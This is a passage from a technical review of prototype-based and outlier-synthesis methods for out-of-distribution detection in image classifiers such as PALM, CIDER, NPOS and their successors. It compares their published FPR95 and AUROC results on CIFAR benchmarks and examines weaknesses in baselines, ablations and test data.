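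- Detection improved as PALM kept more of each image's weights, up to five of the six. The best pruning was therefore very light.

Even without the contrastive loss, PALM had a lower FPR95 than CIDER in the same paper, at 33.8% against 40.9%. The two methods differ in several ways, including the number of prototypes, the speed of the updates and the test-time score. PALM uses the Mahalanobis score by default. With CIDER's KNN score, its FPR95 was 30.2%, so most of its lead remains when both methods use the same score.

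Neither score uses the prototypes, which PALM discards after training. The Mahalanobis score usually represents each class by a single mean, although PALM was designed on the premise that one point cannot represent a class. The score can still work because it measures distance in the penultimate features, before the projection head, and allows for wide variation in some directions.

Using several prototypes per class should help most when classes are broad. CIFAR-10's classes, such as "bird" and "dog", are broader than CIFAR-100's, such as "leopard" and "tulip", and each has ten times as many training images. But on CIFAR-10, PALM's average FPR95 was 15.0%, slightly worse than CIDER's 13.0%, and its AUROC was only slightly better, at 97.6% against 97.3%. CIFAR-10 leaves less room for improvement, which could explain a small gain but not a higher FPR95.

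The extra prototypes add few parameters and little training time. The 600 prototype vectors for CIFAR-100 contain 76,800 numbers, compared with 21.6 million parameters in the network. An epoch took 19.9 seconds with PALM, 19.2 with SupCon and 23.7 with CIDER.

### Training without labels

Because PALM finds groups within a class automatically, it can also look for groups in a whole dataset without class labels. All the images then share one set of prototypes, and the loss for an embedding z with weights w is

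ℓ(z, w) = −log Σ_k w_k exp(p_k·z/τ) / Σ_j exp(p_j·z/τ)

PALM crops or recolours each image to make two views, then computes an embedding and a set of weights for each view. It pairs each view's embedding with the other view's weights and averages the two losses. The network must therefore put both views near the same prototypes, even though they look different. Lu and colleagues took this pairing from SwAV, an earlier method for learning features without labels.

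This version had an average FPR95 of 43.4% on unlabelled CIFAR-100, compared with 53.6% for CSI, which needs about four times as much computation. In the same paper, CIDER had a slightly lower FPR95 of 40.9%, but it used labels.

### Beyond a fixed number of prototypes

Lu and colleagues name one main limitation, which is that the user must choose the number of prototypes and every class gets the same number. Six may be too many for apples and too few for dogs. Later methods replace the fixed set in different ways:

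- DPL, from Peng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Prototype Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses a continuous distribution of prototypes for each class.
- APEX, from Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, chooses a number for each class before training.
- PID, from Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, adds and removes prototypes during training.

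The table gives their average FPR95 over five unfamiliar datasets. It also includes DMPL, a 2025 method that combines coarse and fine prototypes to separate the groups within a class.

| Method | Familiar data | FPR95 | PALM's FPR95 in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | CIFAR-10 | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| DMPL | CIFAR-100 | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| APEX | CIFAR-100 | 29.3% | 33.4% |
| PID | CIFAR-100 | 25.3% | 33.4% |

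The CIFAR-100 gains depend on which PALM result is the baseline. The 33.4% comes from a rerun that the APEX and PID papers share. It is a reasonable baseline because it is within one standard deviation of PALM's three-run average of 31.3%. However, it is 5.4 points worse than PALM's main published result of 28.0%. Compared with 28.0%, APEX shows no gain and PID's gain shrinks from 8.1 points to 2.7. PID's AUROC of 93.9% is also almost the same as PALM's published 93.8%.

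### Distributional prototypes

DPL starts from the view that no finite number of prototypes fully captures the variation within a class. It treats the prototypes of each class as random draws from Gaussian distributions, so that in effect there are infinitely many. The loss then needs the average of exp(p·z/τ) over all possible prototypes p. Estimating this by drawing samples would be slow, but the average has an exact formula. For a Gaussian with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, it is

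E[exp(p·z/τ)] = exp(m·z/τ + zᵀΣz/(2τ²))

The first term in the exponent is the usual similarity to a central prototype. The second is larger for embeddings that point in directions where the class's prototypes vary. With a temperature of 0.1, a variance of 0.01 along z adds 0.5 to the exponent, which multiplies the average by 1.65. An unusual dog therefore counts as a better match if it differs from the central prototype in a way that dogs often do. Peng, Lu and colleagues derive two versions of the loss and recommend the one that converges more stably.

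The CIFAR-10 comparison in the table comes from *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection* (Cheng, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which uses PALM's published figures. Nearly all of DPL's advantage comes from iSUN, Places365 and Textures. PALM was slightly better on SVHN and LSUN, with an FPR95 of about 1% or less on each.

### A separate number for each class

Peng, Zhou and colleagues looked for direct evidence that using a fixed number of prototypes per class does harm. In a PALM network trained on CIFAR-100, they found 55 of the 600 prototypes in "collision", with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to a prototype of another class. The pairs included leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, and bus and train. The contrastive loss is supposed to keep prototypes of different classes apart, so the collisions fit the calculation above that this loss has little influence.

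APEX first passes the training images through DINOv2, a vision model already trained on a large outside collection of images. For each class, it fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of clusters to the resulting features, and picks the number k that minimises the Bayesian information criterion:

N(k) ln n_c − 2 ln L_c(k)

N(k) is the number of parameters in the mixture, n_c the number of images in the class, and L_c(k) the likelihood of the fit. An extra cluster improves the fit but adds parameters, so it is worth adding under this criterion only if the fit improves enough. Training then follows PALM, except that each class has its own number of prototypes instead of six.

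This change removed every collision, though the closest pair of prototypes from different classes was only 9.2 degrees apart (a similarity of 0.987), just above the 8.1-degree threshold for a collision. Average FPR95 fell from 33.4% to 30.1%. When Peng, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the chosen numbers among the classes, FPR95 rose only to 30.8%, an increase well within the reported spread of 1.3 points. This result suggests that matching the number to the class matters little, although they conclude that it is the "cornerstone" of the method.

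APEX also changes the warning score so that knowledge about the prototypes is not lost after training. It gives each prototype a quality score, which is its average similarity to its own images plus its cosine distance from the nearest prototype of another class. It combines these into a confidence for the class, Conf(c), and computes

S(h) = min_c [ (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) / (1 + 0.5 Conf(c)) ]

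where h is the image's feature vector, μ_c the class mean, Σ the shared covariance, and a low value means familiar. A class with high confidence therefore accepts images from farther away. Confidence also rises with the number of prototypes. If a class has K equally good ones, the formula adds τ_q log K to their common quality, where τ_q is another temperature. The new score reduced FPR95 by another 0.8 points, to 29.3%.

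These averages do not match the results for the individual test sets in the same table, which average 28.1% with adaptive numbers alone and 27.7% for the full method, not 30.1% and 29.3%. With adaptive numbers alone, the FPR95 on each of the five sets is also within 0.12 points of what Lu and colleagues published for plain PALM, which is surprisingly close given that the reported spread between runs is as large as 4.8 points on one set. Neither pair of averages is clear evidence of an improvement over PALM's published result.

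### Prototypes that appear and disappear

PID keeps PALM's losses and assignment steps but changes the set of prototypes partway through training. From epoch 200 to 250, it identifies overloaded prototypes by comparing the variance of the embeddings assigned to each prototype with the average for the class's prototypes. If a prototype's variance stays above twice the average, PID splits it in two along the direction in which its embeddings vary most.

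From epoch 250 to 300, PID removes prototypes that have a low boundary score:

B = (distance to the nearest prototype of another class) / (distance to the nearest prototype of the same class)

The threshold is 2.5, and distance is one minus cosine similarity. After any addition or removal, PID waits five epochs to let the network adjust.

Neither rule quite measures how varied a class is. The splitting rule compares prototypes only within a class, so a class whose prototypes are all equally spread out never gains another, however varied its images are. A class with one or two prototypes can't gain any either, because with so few, no prototype's variance can exceed twice the class average.

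The removal rule can delete the variety that PALM was designed to preserve. Suppose two dog prototypes, one for faces and one for running dogs, are 0.3 apart and the nearest cat prototype is 0.6 from each. Their boundary score is 2, so both are candidates for removal. If they were 0.01 apart, and therefore nearly redundant, their score would be 60 and the rule would keep both.

On CIFAR-100, the number of prototypes rose to 726 during training and then fell to 168. If every class kept at least one, at least 32 of the 100 classes ended with exactly one, as in CIDER. The best CIFAR-100 result among these methods therefore comes from a network that ended training with an average of 1.68 prototypes per class. Having several prototypes per class may be useful mainly as a stage in training, though Peng, Yu and colleagues did not test this directly.

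The result also depends heavily on the splitting threshold:

| Splitting threshold (multiple of the class average) | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | 34.7% |
| 1.8 | 33.4% |
| 1.9 | 36.7% |
| 2.0 | 25.3% |
| 2.1 | 38.6% |
| 2.2 | 42.2% |

Only the chosen value clearly beats the PALM rerun's 33.4%. The reported standard deviation at that value is 1.4 points, so a single lucky run probably doesn't explain the result. But a method that adapted to the data would normally do almost as well at neighbouring settings. A developer with no unfamiliar images would also have no obvious way to find that value. Peng, Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sensitivity and suggest self-adjusting thresholds as future work.

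The ablation is also hard to interpret. Without splitting and removal, the method should be close to PALM, but its FPR95 was 43.0%, almost 10 points worse than the PALM rerun. The drop from 43.0% to 25.3% therefore overstates what the two mechanisms add to PALM.

The near-OOD gains are smaller. On four sets that include CIFAR-10 and altered versions of LSUN and ImageNet, average FPR95 was 66.5% for the PALM rerun, 63.6% for PID and 63.3% for APEX. PALM's published AUROC on these sets, 81.8%, is higher than either successor's.

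### Gains from changes other than the number of prototypes

Prototype methods can also improve without more flexible prototypes. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) fixes the prototypes before training according to a hierarchy of classes, so that related classes stay near one another. It places them in hyperbolic space, which suits branching hierarchies because the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. With the same type of network and 128-dimensional embeddings, it did better than CIDER and PALM on far-OOD sets and about as well as PALM on near-OOD sets.

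Cheng and colleagues keep PALM's prototypes and losses and change only the input. They blur a greyscale copy of each image, subtract the result from the unblurred copy, and give the network the remaining edges and fine texture as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. On CIFAR-10, this reduced PALM's average FPR95 from 15.0% to 9.6%, which is most of the improvement that DPL achieved by changing the prototypes.

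Their experiments on CIFAR-100 also suggest that tighter classes do not always make unfamiliar images easier to detect. As a control, they trained a network whose fourth channel contained only zeros. It had the least variation within classes of the networks they compared, but its FPR95 was much worse than the edge-channel network's. They explain that the Mahalanobis score weights some directions more than others, so shrinking a class overall need not reduce the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar scores.

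## Prototypes with synthetic outliers: NPOS

CIDER and PALM train on familiar images alone, so they never train the network to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, argue that training should include this task. Their method, NPOS, combines a prototype loss with a second loss that separates familiar embeddings from synthetic outliers, artificial points that stand in for unfamiliar data.

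The argument for training on outliers is that a classification loss only trains the network to tell known classes apart. The boundary between cat and dog extends indefinitely through feature space, and nothing in the loss marks where the dog region ends. Liu and colleagues had already shown that training on outliers can work, using web photographs, but synthetic outliers can be generated from the familiar data alone.

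### VOS: outliers from fitted Gaussians

*VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the forerunner of NPOS, makes outliers in feature space because generating whole images is harder and less stable. It fits the same Gaussians as the Mahalanobis score and re-estimates them during training from up to 1,000 recent examples of each class. It then draws 10,000 points from each Gaussian and keeps only the least likely one.

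The classifier's last layer turns each outlier v into logits, just as it does with the features of an image, and the logits give an energy E(v). A small network φ learns to separate the energies of outliers from those of familiar images x:

L = −avg_v log s(φ(E(v))) − avg_x log s(−φ(E(x))), with s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

VOS adds this to the ordinary classification loss and uses s(−φ(E(x))) as its test-time score.

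Du and colleagues mainly tested VOS on object detection, where a network locates and labels each object in a picture. On one such task, they compared several kinds of outlier. AUROC was 88.7% with VOS, 83.7% with images from a generative network, 86.0% with vectors of pure Gaussian noise and 68.0% with familiar features plus noise. Training on real outlier photographs gave 90.2%. VOS came close to that result, but pure noise was less than 3 points behind VOS. On CIFAR-10, VOS had an average FPR95 of 24.9%, compared with 33.0% for the energy score on an ordinary network of the same design.

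If a class is Gaussian in 512 dimensions, the least likely of 10,000 points drawn from it is only about 12% farther from the mean, in Mahalanobis distance, than a typical point. Its squared distance is about 640, compared with about 512 for a typical point, and the 12% comes from taking square roots. Real features can vary more than they would under a Gaussian, as Müller and Hein found for feature lengths, so some real images may lie just as far out.

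### How NPOS makes and uses its outliers

NPOS works from individual embeddings, as the KNN score does, instead of modeling each class as a Gaussian. The numbers below are for training on CIFAR from scratch, except the number of candidates, which comes from the main ImageNet experiments.

1. Store the 600 most recent embeddings of each class.
2. Scale them to length one and find each embedding's distance to its 300th nearest neighbour in the same class. The 200 embeddings with the largest distances are the "boundary samples".
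3. Draw 1,000 candidates around each boundary sample h by adding Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, v ~ N(h, σ²I).
4. Keep the candidate with the largest nearest-neighbour distance as an outlier.
5. Train a small binary classifier φ to give high values to familiar embeddings and low values to outliers:

R_open = −avg_v log s(−φ(v)) − avg_x log s(φ(h(x)))

The term "boundary" is loose, since it covers a third of the stored embeddings. With 600 embeddings, an embedding's distance to its 300th neighbour is roughly its median distance to the rest of its class, so the procedure selects generally atypical images and not only those at the edge.

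The other loss shapes the embedding. If f_j is the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the prototype of class j, y is the correct class, and ‖f‖ is the length of the vector of all these similarities, the loss is

R_closed = −log [ exp(f_y/(τ‖f‖)) / Σ_j exp(f_j/(τ‖f‖)) ]

This is CIDER's compactness loss, apart from the division by ‖f‖. NPOS has no dispersion loss. It updates its prototypes with CIDER's moving average when training from scratch, but when fine-tuning CLIP it uses CLIP's embedding of each class name as a fixed prototype.

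The total loss is R_closed plus a weighted R_open, with a weight of 0.1 when training from scratch. R_open, the outlier loss, is added only after 200 of 500 epochs, or after 10 of 20 when fine-tuning on ImageNet-100 (100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes). Tao and colleagues suggest waiting because earlier embeddings are not yet well formed. Synthetic outliers have no corresponding images, so R_open affects the encoder mainly through the familiar images, moving their embeddings to the familiar side of φ's boundary.

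The published settings for NPOS suggest that its outliers scatter more widely than Tao and colleagues imply when they describe them as sprayed around the boundary samples. With σ² = 0.1 and 512 features, the noise typically has length about 7, while the normalised embeddings have length 1. If NPOS adds the noise to the normalised embeddings, an outlier typically points about 82 degrees away from its boundary sample. On CIFAR-10, the ten prototypes span at most ten of the 512 dimensions, so about 98% of the noise's squared length falls outside their span. In CIDER's embedding, many unfamiliar images also pointed partly outside the prototypes' span. This could explain why crude outliers help, and why pure noise did so well in the VOS comparison.

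### The rejection-sampling argument

Tao and colleagues justify NPOS as a form of rejection sampling, which draws candidates from an easy distribution and discards those that don't meet a condition. The easy distribution here is a density estimate P̂, made by placing a small Gaussian on each of the n training embeddings and averaging:

P̂(z) = (1/n) Σ_i N(z; h(x_i), σ²I)

Picking a training embedding at random and adding noise gives an exact draw v from P̂. The sampler keeps v if P̂(v) is below a threshold β, so the outliers follow the familiar distribution restricted to its sparse regions. If the familiar examples came only from regions where P̂ exceeds β, they would not overlap with the outliers, and an ideal binary classifier would put its boundary exactly where P̂ = β.

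The practical algorithm differs from this scheme in several ways. Most random draws would land in dense regions (if 5% fell below β, each outlier would take about 20 draws), so NPOS starts only from boundary samples. It uses nearest-neighbour distance instead of density. It keeps the farthest candidate around each boundary sample rather than every candidate below β, so it has no fixed threshold. It also trains φ on all familiar embeddings, including the boundary samples. The result about the ideal classifier therefore motivates NPOS but does not apply to the algorithm Tao and colleagues ran.

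Even the ideal version would learn to recognise rare inputs rather than unfamiliar ones. A dog photographed from an odd angle could count as an outlier because its embedding falls in a sparse region, while a fox would count as familiar if its embedding fell among those of dogs.

### A softmax score on a prototype embedding

NPOS does not use φ after training. It scores a test image by the maximum softmax probability, using the cosine similarities divided by τ as logits. NPOS belongs to both families because its training gathers each class around a prototype and its score is the oldest output-based score. At test time it needs the prototypes, whereas CIDER and PALM need the training embeddings, so for CIFAR-10 it stores ten vectors instead of 50,000.

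A softmax score over prototype similarities doesn't change when every similarity shifts by the same amount. An image with similarity 0.9 to one prototype and 0.3 to the others therefore gets the same score as an image with 0.6 to one and 0 to the others. The second image is much farther from its nearest prototype, which a distance score could detect.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran NPOS with the KNN score instead. Testing took 107 seconds, compared with 5.8 for VOS, because of the nearest-neighbour search. The version of NPOS that Tao and colleagues published does not need this search at test time.

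### Which part does the work

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last two blocks of CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet-100 and tested it on four unfamiliar sets of plants, scenes and textures. Their experiments fill in a grid of average FPR95 by classification loss and type of outlier:

| Classification loss | No outliers | Gaussian outliers (as in VOS) | NPOS outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 41.87% | 19.16% | 17.94% |
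| Cosine-prototype loss | 32.68% | 15.08% | 5.76% |

The upper middle result is for VOS itself, which uses its own test-time score. The lower middle result is for VOS+, which uses the loss and prototypes of NPOS and differs from full NPOS only in how it makes the outliers. The lower left result comes from a run where the outlier loss was set to start at epoch 20 of 20, so the run in effect never used it.

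The largest reductions in FPR95 come from adding outliers at all. With the prototype loss, Gaussian outliers lower FPR95 by 17.6 points, and switching to NPOS outliers lowers it by another 9.3. With cross-entropy, the same switch lowers FPR95 by only 1.2 points. NPOS's method of generating outliers therefore seems to matter much more when the embedding has compact classes, which fits Tao and colleagues' claim that the two losses support each other.

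In this experiment, fine-tuning CLIP with the prototype loss alone made detection worse. Without fine-tuning, CLIP had an FPR95 of 24.7% when scored in the same way against its class-name embeddings, 8 points lower than after fine-tuning with the prototype loss. Fine-tuning raised classification accuracy from 89.3% to 94.2%, and adding the outlier loss more than reversed the decline in detection.

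The 5.76% also comes from a favourable run. Over five runs, NPOS averaged 7.43%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and VOS averaged 18.26%. With the NPOS average, its lead over VOS+ narrows from 9.3 points to 7.7, still well beyond the variation between runs. NPOS also beat KNN and energy with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, though its results depend on settings such as the number of candidates.

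These experiments do not compare synthetic outliers with CIDER's dispersion loss, but *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* does, by fine-tuning the same pretrained networks for 20 epochs with each method. On CIFAR-10, NPOS left the classes closer together than CIDER did (90.6 degrees against 95.5) but separated familiar from unfamiliar images more widely (70.5 degrees against 59.0). This is further evidence that wide spacing between classes is not the only way to make unfamiliar images stand out. However, the effect on detection was small. NPOS had a better average FPR95 than CIDER on CIFAR-10 (14.4% against 16.3%) but a slightly worse one on CIFAR-100 (51.4% against 49.6%).

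### Misplaced outliers

Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023), in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, object that VOS checks only that a synthetic outlier is unlikely for the class whose Gaussian produced it. An outlier generated from the cat Gaussian may therefore land where real dogs do, and training on it would teach the network to reject dogs.

Kumar and colleagues instead fit one density to all the classes together, using a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can both generate points and compute how likely each one is. In their experiments, generating more points and keeping only the least likely one improved detection up to a limit, beyond which the outlier was probably too far away to be informative. When they generated 200 points, keeping more than one made detection worse, which they attribute to some of those points lying well inside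 the familiar data.

NPOS is open to the same objection because it also measures distances within one class at a time. Tao and colleagues tested a version that measures distances to all classes. Its FPR95 was 7.99%, worse than the main run's 5.76% but close to the five-run average of 7.43%. Checking the other classes made no clear difference, so outliers that land in another class do not seem to be a major problem on ImageNet-100.

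Huang, Chen and Hsu (2024), in *OVOR*, observe that NPOS can produce outliers that lie within the training samples. They use NPOS for a different task, class-incremental learning, where a network learns groups of classes one after another without keeping the earlier images. Their loss pushes the energy of each outlier above −3, while familiar images should stay below −24. An outlier that looks familiar, with an energy of −23, is 20 below its target. A squared loss would penalize it by 400, enough to dominate training. They use the Huber loss, which grows in proportion to large errors instead of squaring them and gives a penalty of 19.5.

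Average accuracy was 73.3% without outliers. Adding them raised it to 73.8% with the squared loss and 75.6% with the Huber loss. Misplaced outliers could therefore cancel most of the benefit, although Huang and colleagues don't report how many were misplaced.

How such outliers arise is less obvious. In hundreds of dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so adding it to an embedding usually increases the distance to every stored embedding, and NPOS then keeps the farthest candidates. But the logits depend on only a few directions, and most of the noise falls outside them, so a dog embedding plus noise may be far from every real dog and still have a dog's logits and energy. If so, the problem lies partly in judging the outliers by energy, and NPOS avoids that part because its φ takes the whole embedding as input.

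*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) points out that synthetic outliers may overlap with familiar data, however carefully a method samples them, if the network's feature space does not separate normal from abnormal regions well.

### Newer ways to place outliers

That paper uses principal component analysis to find directions in which familiar features vary little, and places outliers along them. A short step in such a direction leaves the familiar data, so the outliers can be close to a class without being typical of it. The aim is to imitate near-OOD inputs, which the paper considers the most likely to cause serious failures.

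HamOS, the method in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead starts midway between the prototypes of two neighbouring classes. It gives the point a random push and simulates its motion over the hypersphere, favouring places far from both classes. Repeating this produces a chain of outliers, some close to the familiar data and others far from it. The measure of distance is the average over the two classes of the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour:

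P_OOD(z) = ½ (‖z − z_u(k)‖ + ‖z − z_v(k)‖)

where z_u(k) and z_v(k) are the k-th nearest embeddings in classes u and v. HamOS rejects a move if the new point is much more likely than the starting midpoint to belong to any known class, which addresses the objection of Kumar and colleagues directly. The paper also criticises NPOS for producing outliers that bunch together, but its evidence is only a two-dimensional plot.

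HamOS uses CIDER's loss for the familiar images, so comparing the two roughly shows what the outliers add. Average FPR95 fell from 16.3% with CIDER to 10.5% with HamOS on CIFAR-10, and from 49.6% to 46.7% on CIFAR-100. HamOS also trains an ordinary classifier alongside the embedding, so the outliers may not account for the whole gain. The printed outlier loss appears to have the wrong sign, because minimising it would pull each outlier toward a single class, the opposite of the stated aim.

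Gong and colleagues question whether training needs outliers. They argue that no sample of outliers can cover every kind of unfamiliar input, and that a network may become good only at detecting inputs like those it trained on. In their tests with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, NPOS had an FPR95 of 31.4% on SVHN's house numbers but 77.7% on MNIST's handwritten digits. The energy score, which involves no training on outliers, had 57.6% on MNIST.

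POP (Prototypical Outlier Proxy) gives the classifier a few extra prototypes that stand for "none of these", and fixes all the prototypes before training. The similarity between two classes is 1/(d + 1), where d is their distance in a hierarchy of class names, so deer and horse are closer than deer and ship. The proxies sit slightly farther from every class than any two classes are from each other. For CIFAR-10, the largest distance between classes is 3 and a proxy distance of 4 worked best, which gives similarities of 0.25 and 0.2.

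No training example is assigned to a proxy, so the proxies appear only in the softmax denominator. Training therefore lowers the loss on a familiar image by moving its embedding away from the proxies as well as from the wrong classes. POP also penalizes confusion between unrelated classes more than confusion between related ones. Training on CIFAR-10 took 9 seconds per round with POP, 22 with VOS and 65 with NPOS.

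POP had an average FPR95 of 16.5% on CIFAR-10 and 47.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 24.2% and 57.5% for NPOS. The proxies explain only part of this difference. Adding them to the rest of the method lowered FPR95 by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CIFAR-100, whereas replacing the hierarchy with random perpendicular prototypes raised it by 15.9 and 15.2 points. The full method's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is also inconsistent, at 16.5% in the main comparison but 21.3% in the experiment that isolates the proxies. The training schedule may also have favoured POP, since Gong and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR, while Tao and colleagues trained NPOS for 500 and started the outlier loss only at epoch 200.

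## Which unfamiliar images each family catches in tests on small images

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, CIDER, NPOS and PALM detect house numbers, textures and some scenes far better than softmax or energy scores do, but they do worse on average on near-OOD images, which are photographs of other objects. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, they beat softmax and energy scores on most unfamiliar sets, including near-OOD ones, but contrastive training without prototypes does almost as well.

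The table shows FPR95 in percent on five far-OOD sets. In each cell, the first number is for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and the second for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Energy | KNN+ | CIDER | NPOS | PALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 79 / 60 | 67 / 54 | 39 / 3 | 23 / 3 | 11 / 5 | 3 / 0.3 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 83 / 45 | 60 / 10 | 49 / 8 | 16 / 5 | 21 / 4 | 10 / 1 |
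| iSUN (scenes) | 85 / 55 | 67 / 28 | 75 / 25 | 72 / 20 | 36 / 14 | 29 / 34 |
| Textures | 87 / 66 | 79 / 55 | 57 / 10 | 44 / 12 | 25 / 8 | 34 / 10 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 84 / 62 | 81 / 43 | 81 / 23 | 80 / 24 | 68 / 18 | 65 / 29 |

The first four columns come from Ming and colleagues and the last two from Lu and colleagues. Both groups used a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100 and the smaller ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The softmax and energy networks trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100 and 100 on CIFAR-10. The other methods trained for 500 epochs on each dataset.

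### CIDER's gain on CIFAR-100, set by set

The main result that Ming and colleagues report for CIDER is a 13.33-point reduction in average FPR95 compared with KNN+. Both methods use the KNN score, so the difference comes from training. The 13.33 points are the average of five very different changes:

- LSUN: 32.8 points
- SVHN: 16.1 points
- Textures: 13.3 points
- iSUN: 3.3 points
- Places365: 1.1 points

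LSUN alone accounts for almost half of CIDER's total gain over KNN+. KNN+ accepts 49 of every 100 LSUN images as familiar, while CIDER accepts 16. On Places365, KNN+ accepts 81 of every 100 images and CIDER accepts 80. Averaging CIDER's results over three training runs changes its gain to 27 points on LSUN and 13 on iSUN, but the gain on Places365 stays close to 1.

The average AUROC rises by only 1.5 points, from 86.1% to 87.7%. It rises by 7.0 points on LSUN but falls by 4.2 on Places365. CIDER's AUROC on Places365 is 73.4%, while softmax and energy scores from an ordinary classifier reach 74.2% and 76.4%. Energy also does better than CIDER on iSUN, with an FPR95 of 66.5% against 71.7% and an AUROC of 84.5% against 83.0%.

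On Places365, CIDER has a slightly better FPR95 than KNN+ but a clearly worse AUROC, because the scenes it misses rank higher among the familiar images. A scene that CIDER misses outscores a randomly chosen familiar image about 33% of the time, compared with about 27% for KNN+. These percentages follow from the two metrics. Every image that a detector catches at the FPR95 threshold scores below at least 95% of familiar images, so the FPR95 and AUROC together determine fairly closely how the missed images rank.

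Changing the test-time score does not remove the unevenness. When Ming and colleagues used the Mahalanobis score on both networks, CIDER's training lowered the average FPR95 from 67.2% to 44.4%. FPR95 fell by 68 points on LSUN but rose by 2.6 points on Places365.

A classifier without prototypes can detect house numbers almost as well as CIDER. One trained with cross-entropy plus SimCLR's contrastive loss had an FPR95 of 24.8% on SVHN, compared with CIDER's 23.1%. ProxyAnchor, an image-retrieval method that learns a reference vector for each class, missed 87.2% of the house numbers. It had the best FPR95 on Places365 in that comparison, at 70.1%, although it has no loss that spreads the reference vectors apart. This fits the earlier comparison of CIDER's two losses, in which adding the dispersion loss lowered AUROC on Places365 from 79.63% to 73.43%. However, 79.63% is also CIDER's FPR95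 on Places365 in the main results, so the higher AUROC could be a copying error.

### Where PALM and NPOS gain and lose

PALM's improvement on CIFAR-100 is larger than CIDER's and spread more evenly across the test sets. Compared with KNN+, PALM reduces average FPR95 by 32.2 points, from 60.2% to 28.0%. The reductions are 46 points on iSUN, 39 on LSUN, 36 on SVHN, 24 on Textures and 16 on Places365.

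Lu and colleagues also reran CIDER and got an average false-positive rate of 40.9%, better than the published 46.9%. PALM's average is 12.8 points lower than that. Its lead is 20 points on LSUN, 17 on iSUN, 15 on Places365, 9 on SVHN and 2 on Textures. PALM largely overcomes CIDER's weakness on Places365, with an AUROC of 84.7%, but it still accepts almost two-thirds of those scenes as familiar.

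PALM's clearest success is on house numbers. It accepts 3.3% of them as familiar, compared with 66.9% for energy, and three training runs gave nearly the same result. NPOS does better than PALM on Textures, with an FPR95 of 24.9% against 33.6%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic outliers that NPOS uses in training.

On CIFAR-10, PALM's average FPR95 is 15.0%, worse than CIDER's 13.0% and NPOS's 9.6%. It is also slightly worse than the averages of KNN+ and SSD+, which use no prototypes in training. PALM accepts fewer house numbers, LSUN scenes and textures than CIDER, but CIDER already accepts only 3% of the house numbers and about 5% of the LSUN scenes, which leaves little room for improvement. PALM's FPR95 is 13.9 points higher than CIDER's on iSUN and 4.9 points higher on Places365, which outweighs its gains on the other three sets.

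PALM accepts more iSUN scenes when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data (34.1%) than when CIFAR-100 is (28.7%), while every other method in the table does much better on iSUN with CIFAR-10. The difference in network size may contribute, but CIDER and KNN+ used the same two sizes and did not show this reversal.

NPOS has the lowest average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 but also the lowest average AUROC of the five methods, at 95.2%, while the others are between 97.2% and 97.6%. On Places365 it misses 17.6% of the scenes, compared with 23.9% for CIDER. By the same reasoning as before, a scene that NPOS misses outscores a random familiar image between 26% and 49% of the time, compared with between 9% and 25% for CIDER. On these figures, a user who needs a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would choose NPOS, but one willing to reject more familiar images to catch nearly every unfamiliar one might prefer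 CIDER.

### What resizing does to the results

Photographs from collections such as ImageNet are typically hundreds of pixels wide, while CIFAR images are 32, so researchers have to shrink or crop the photographs before using them to test a CIFAR network. Good software shrinks a photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels. Software that keeps only scattered pixels makes smooth edges jagged and turns fine patterns into speckle.

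Tack and colleagues, who developed CSI, found that the widely used small versions of LSUN and ImageNet contain artefacts from faulty resizing. A detector can pick up these artefacts from simple image statistics without recognising that the object is new, so the team made corrected versions. Zhang and colleagues cite this finding as their reason for leaving the resized sets out of OpenOOD v1.5.

Lu and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-100 with both the older and the corrected ImageNet images, which makes it possible to see who benefits from the artefacts:

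- PALM's FPR95 was 27.0% on the resized images and 66.2% on the corrected ones.
- CIDER's was 56.9% and 78.8%.
- KNN+ had 68.5% and 75.5%.
- Softmax had 86.3% on both.
- Energy had 80.9% and 79.0%.

The artefacts therefore improve detection by 39 points for PALM and 22 for CIDER, but not for softmax or energy. The two versions may not contain exactly the same photographs, but a difference in content would probably have affected softmax as well.

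A detector that reacts to resizing marks is picking up a real difference, because its training images lack those marks. But it would presumably also flag an image of a leopard, a familiar class, if it were shrunk in the same way, so a test with such images does not measure how well the detector recognises new classes.

Lu and colleagues count these two ImageNet sets, the corrected LSUN and CIFAR-10 as near-OOD, and report that PALM's average FPR95 on them is 13.5 points lower than CIDER's. Without the resized ImageNet images, the gap shrinks to 8.0 points. PALM's AUROC over the remaining three sets is 77.3%, almost the same as KNN+'s 77.1%, while CIDER's is 73.7%. On CIFAR-10 images, PALM's FPR95 is 87.3%, compared with 95% for random guessing, and every other method in the comparison except softmax does better.

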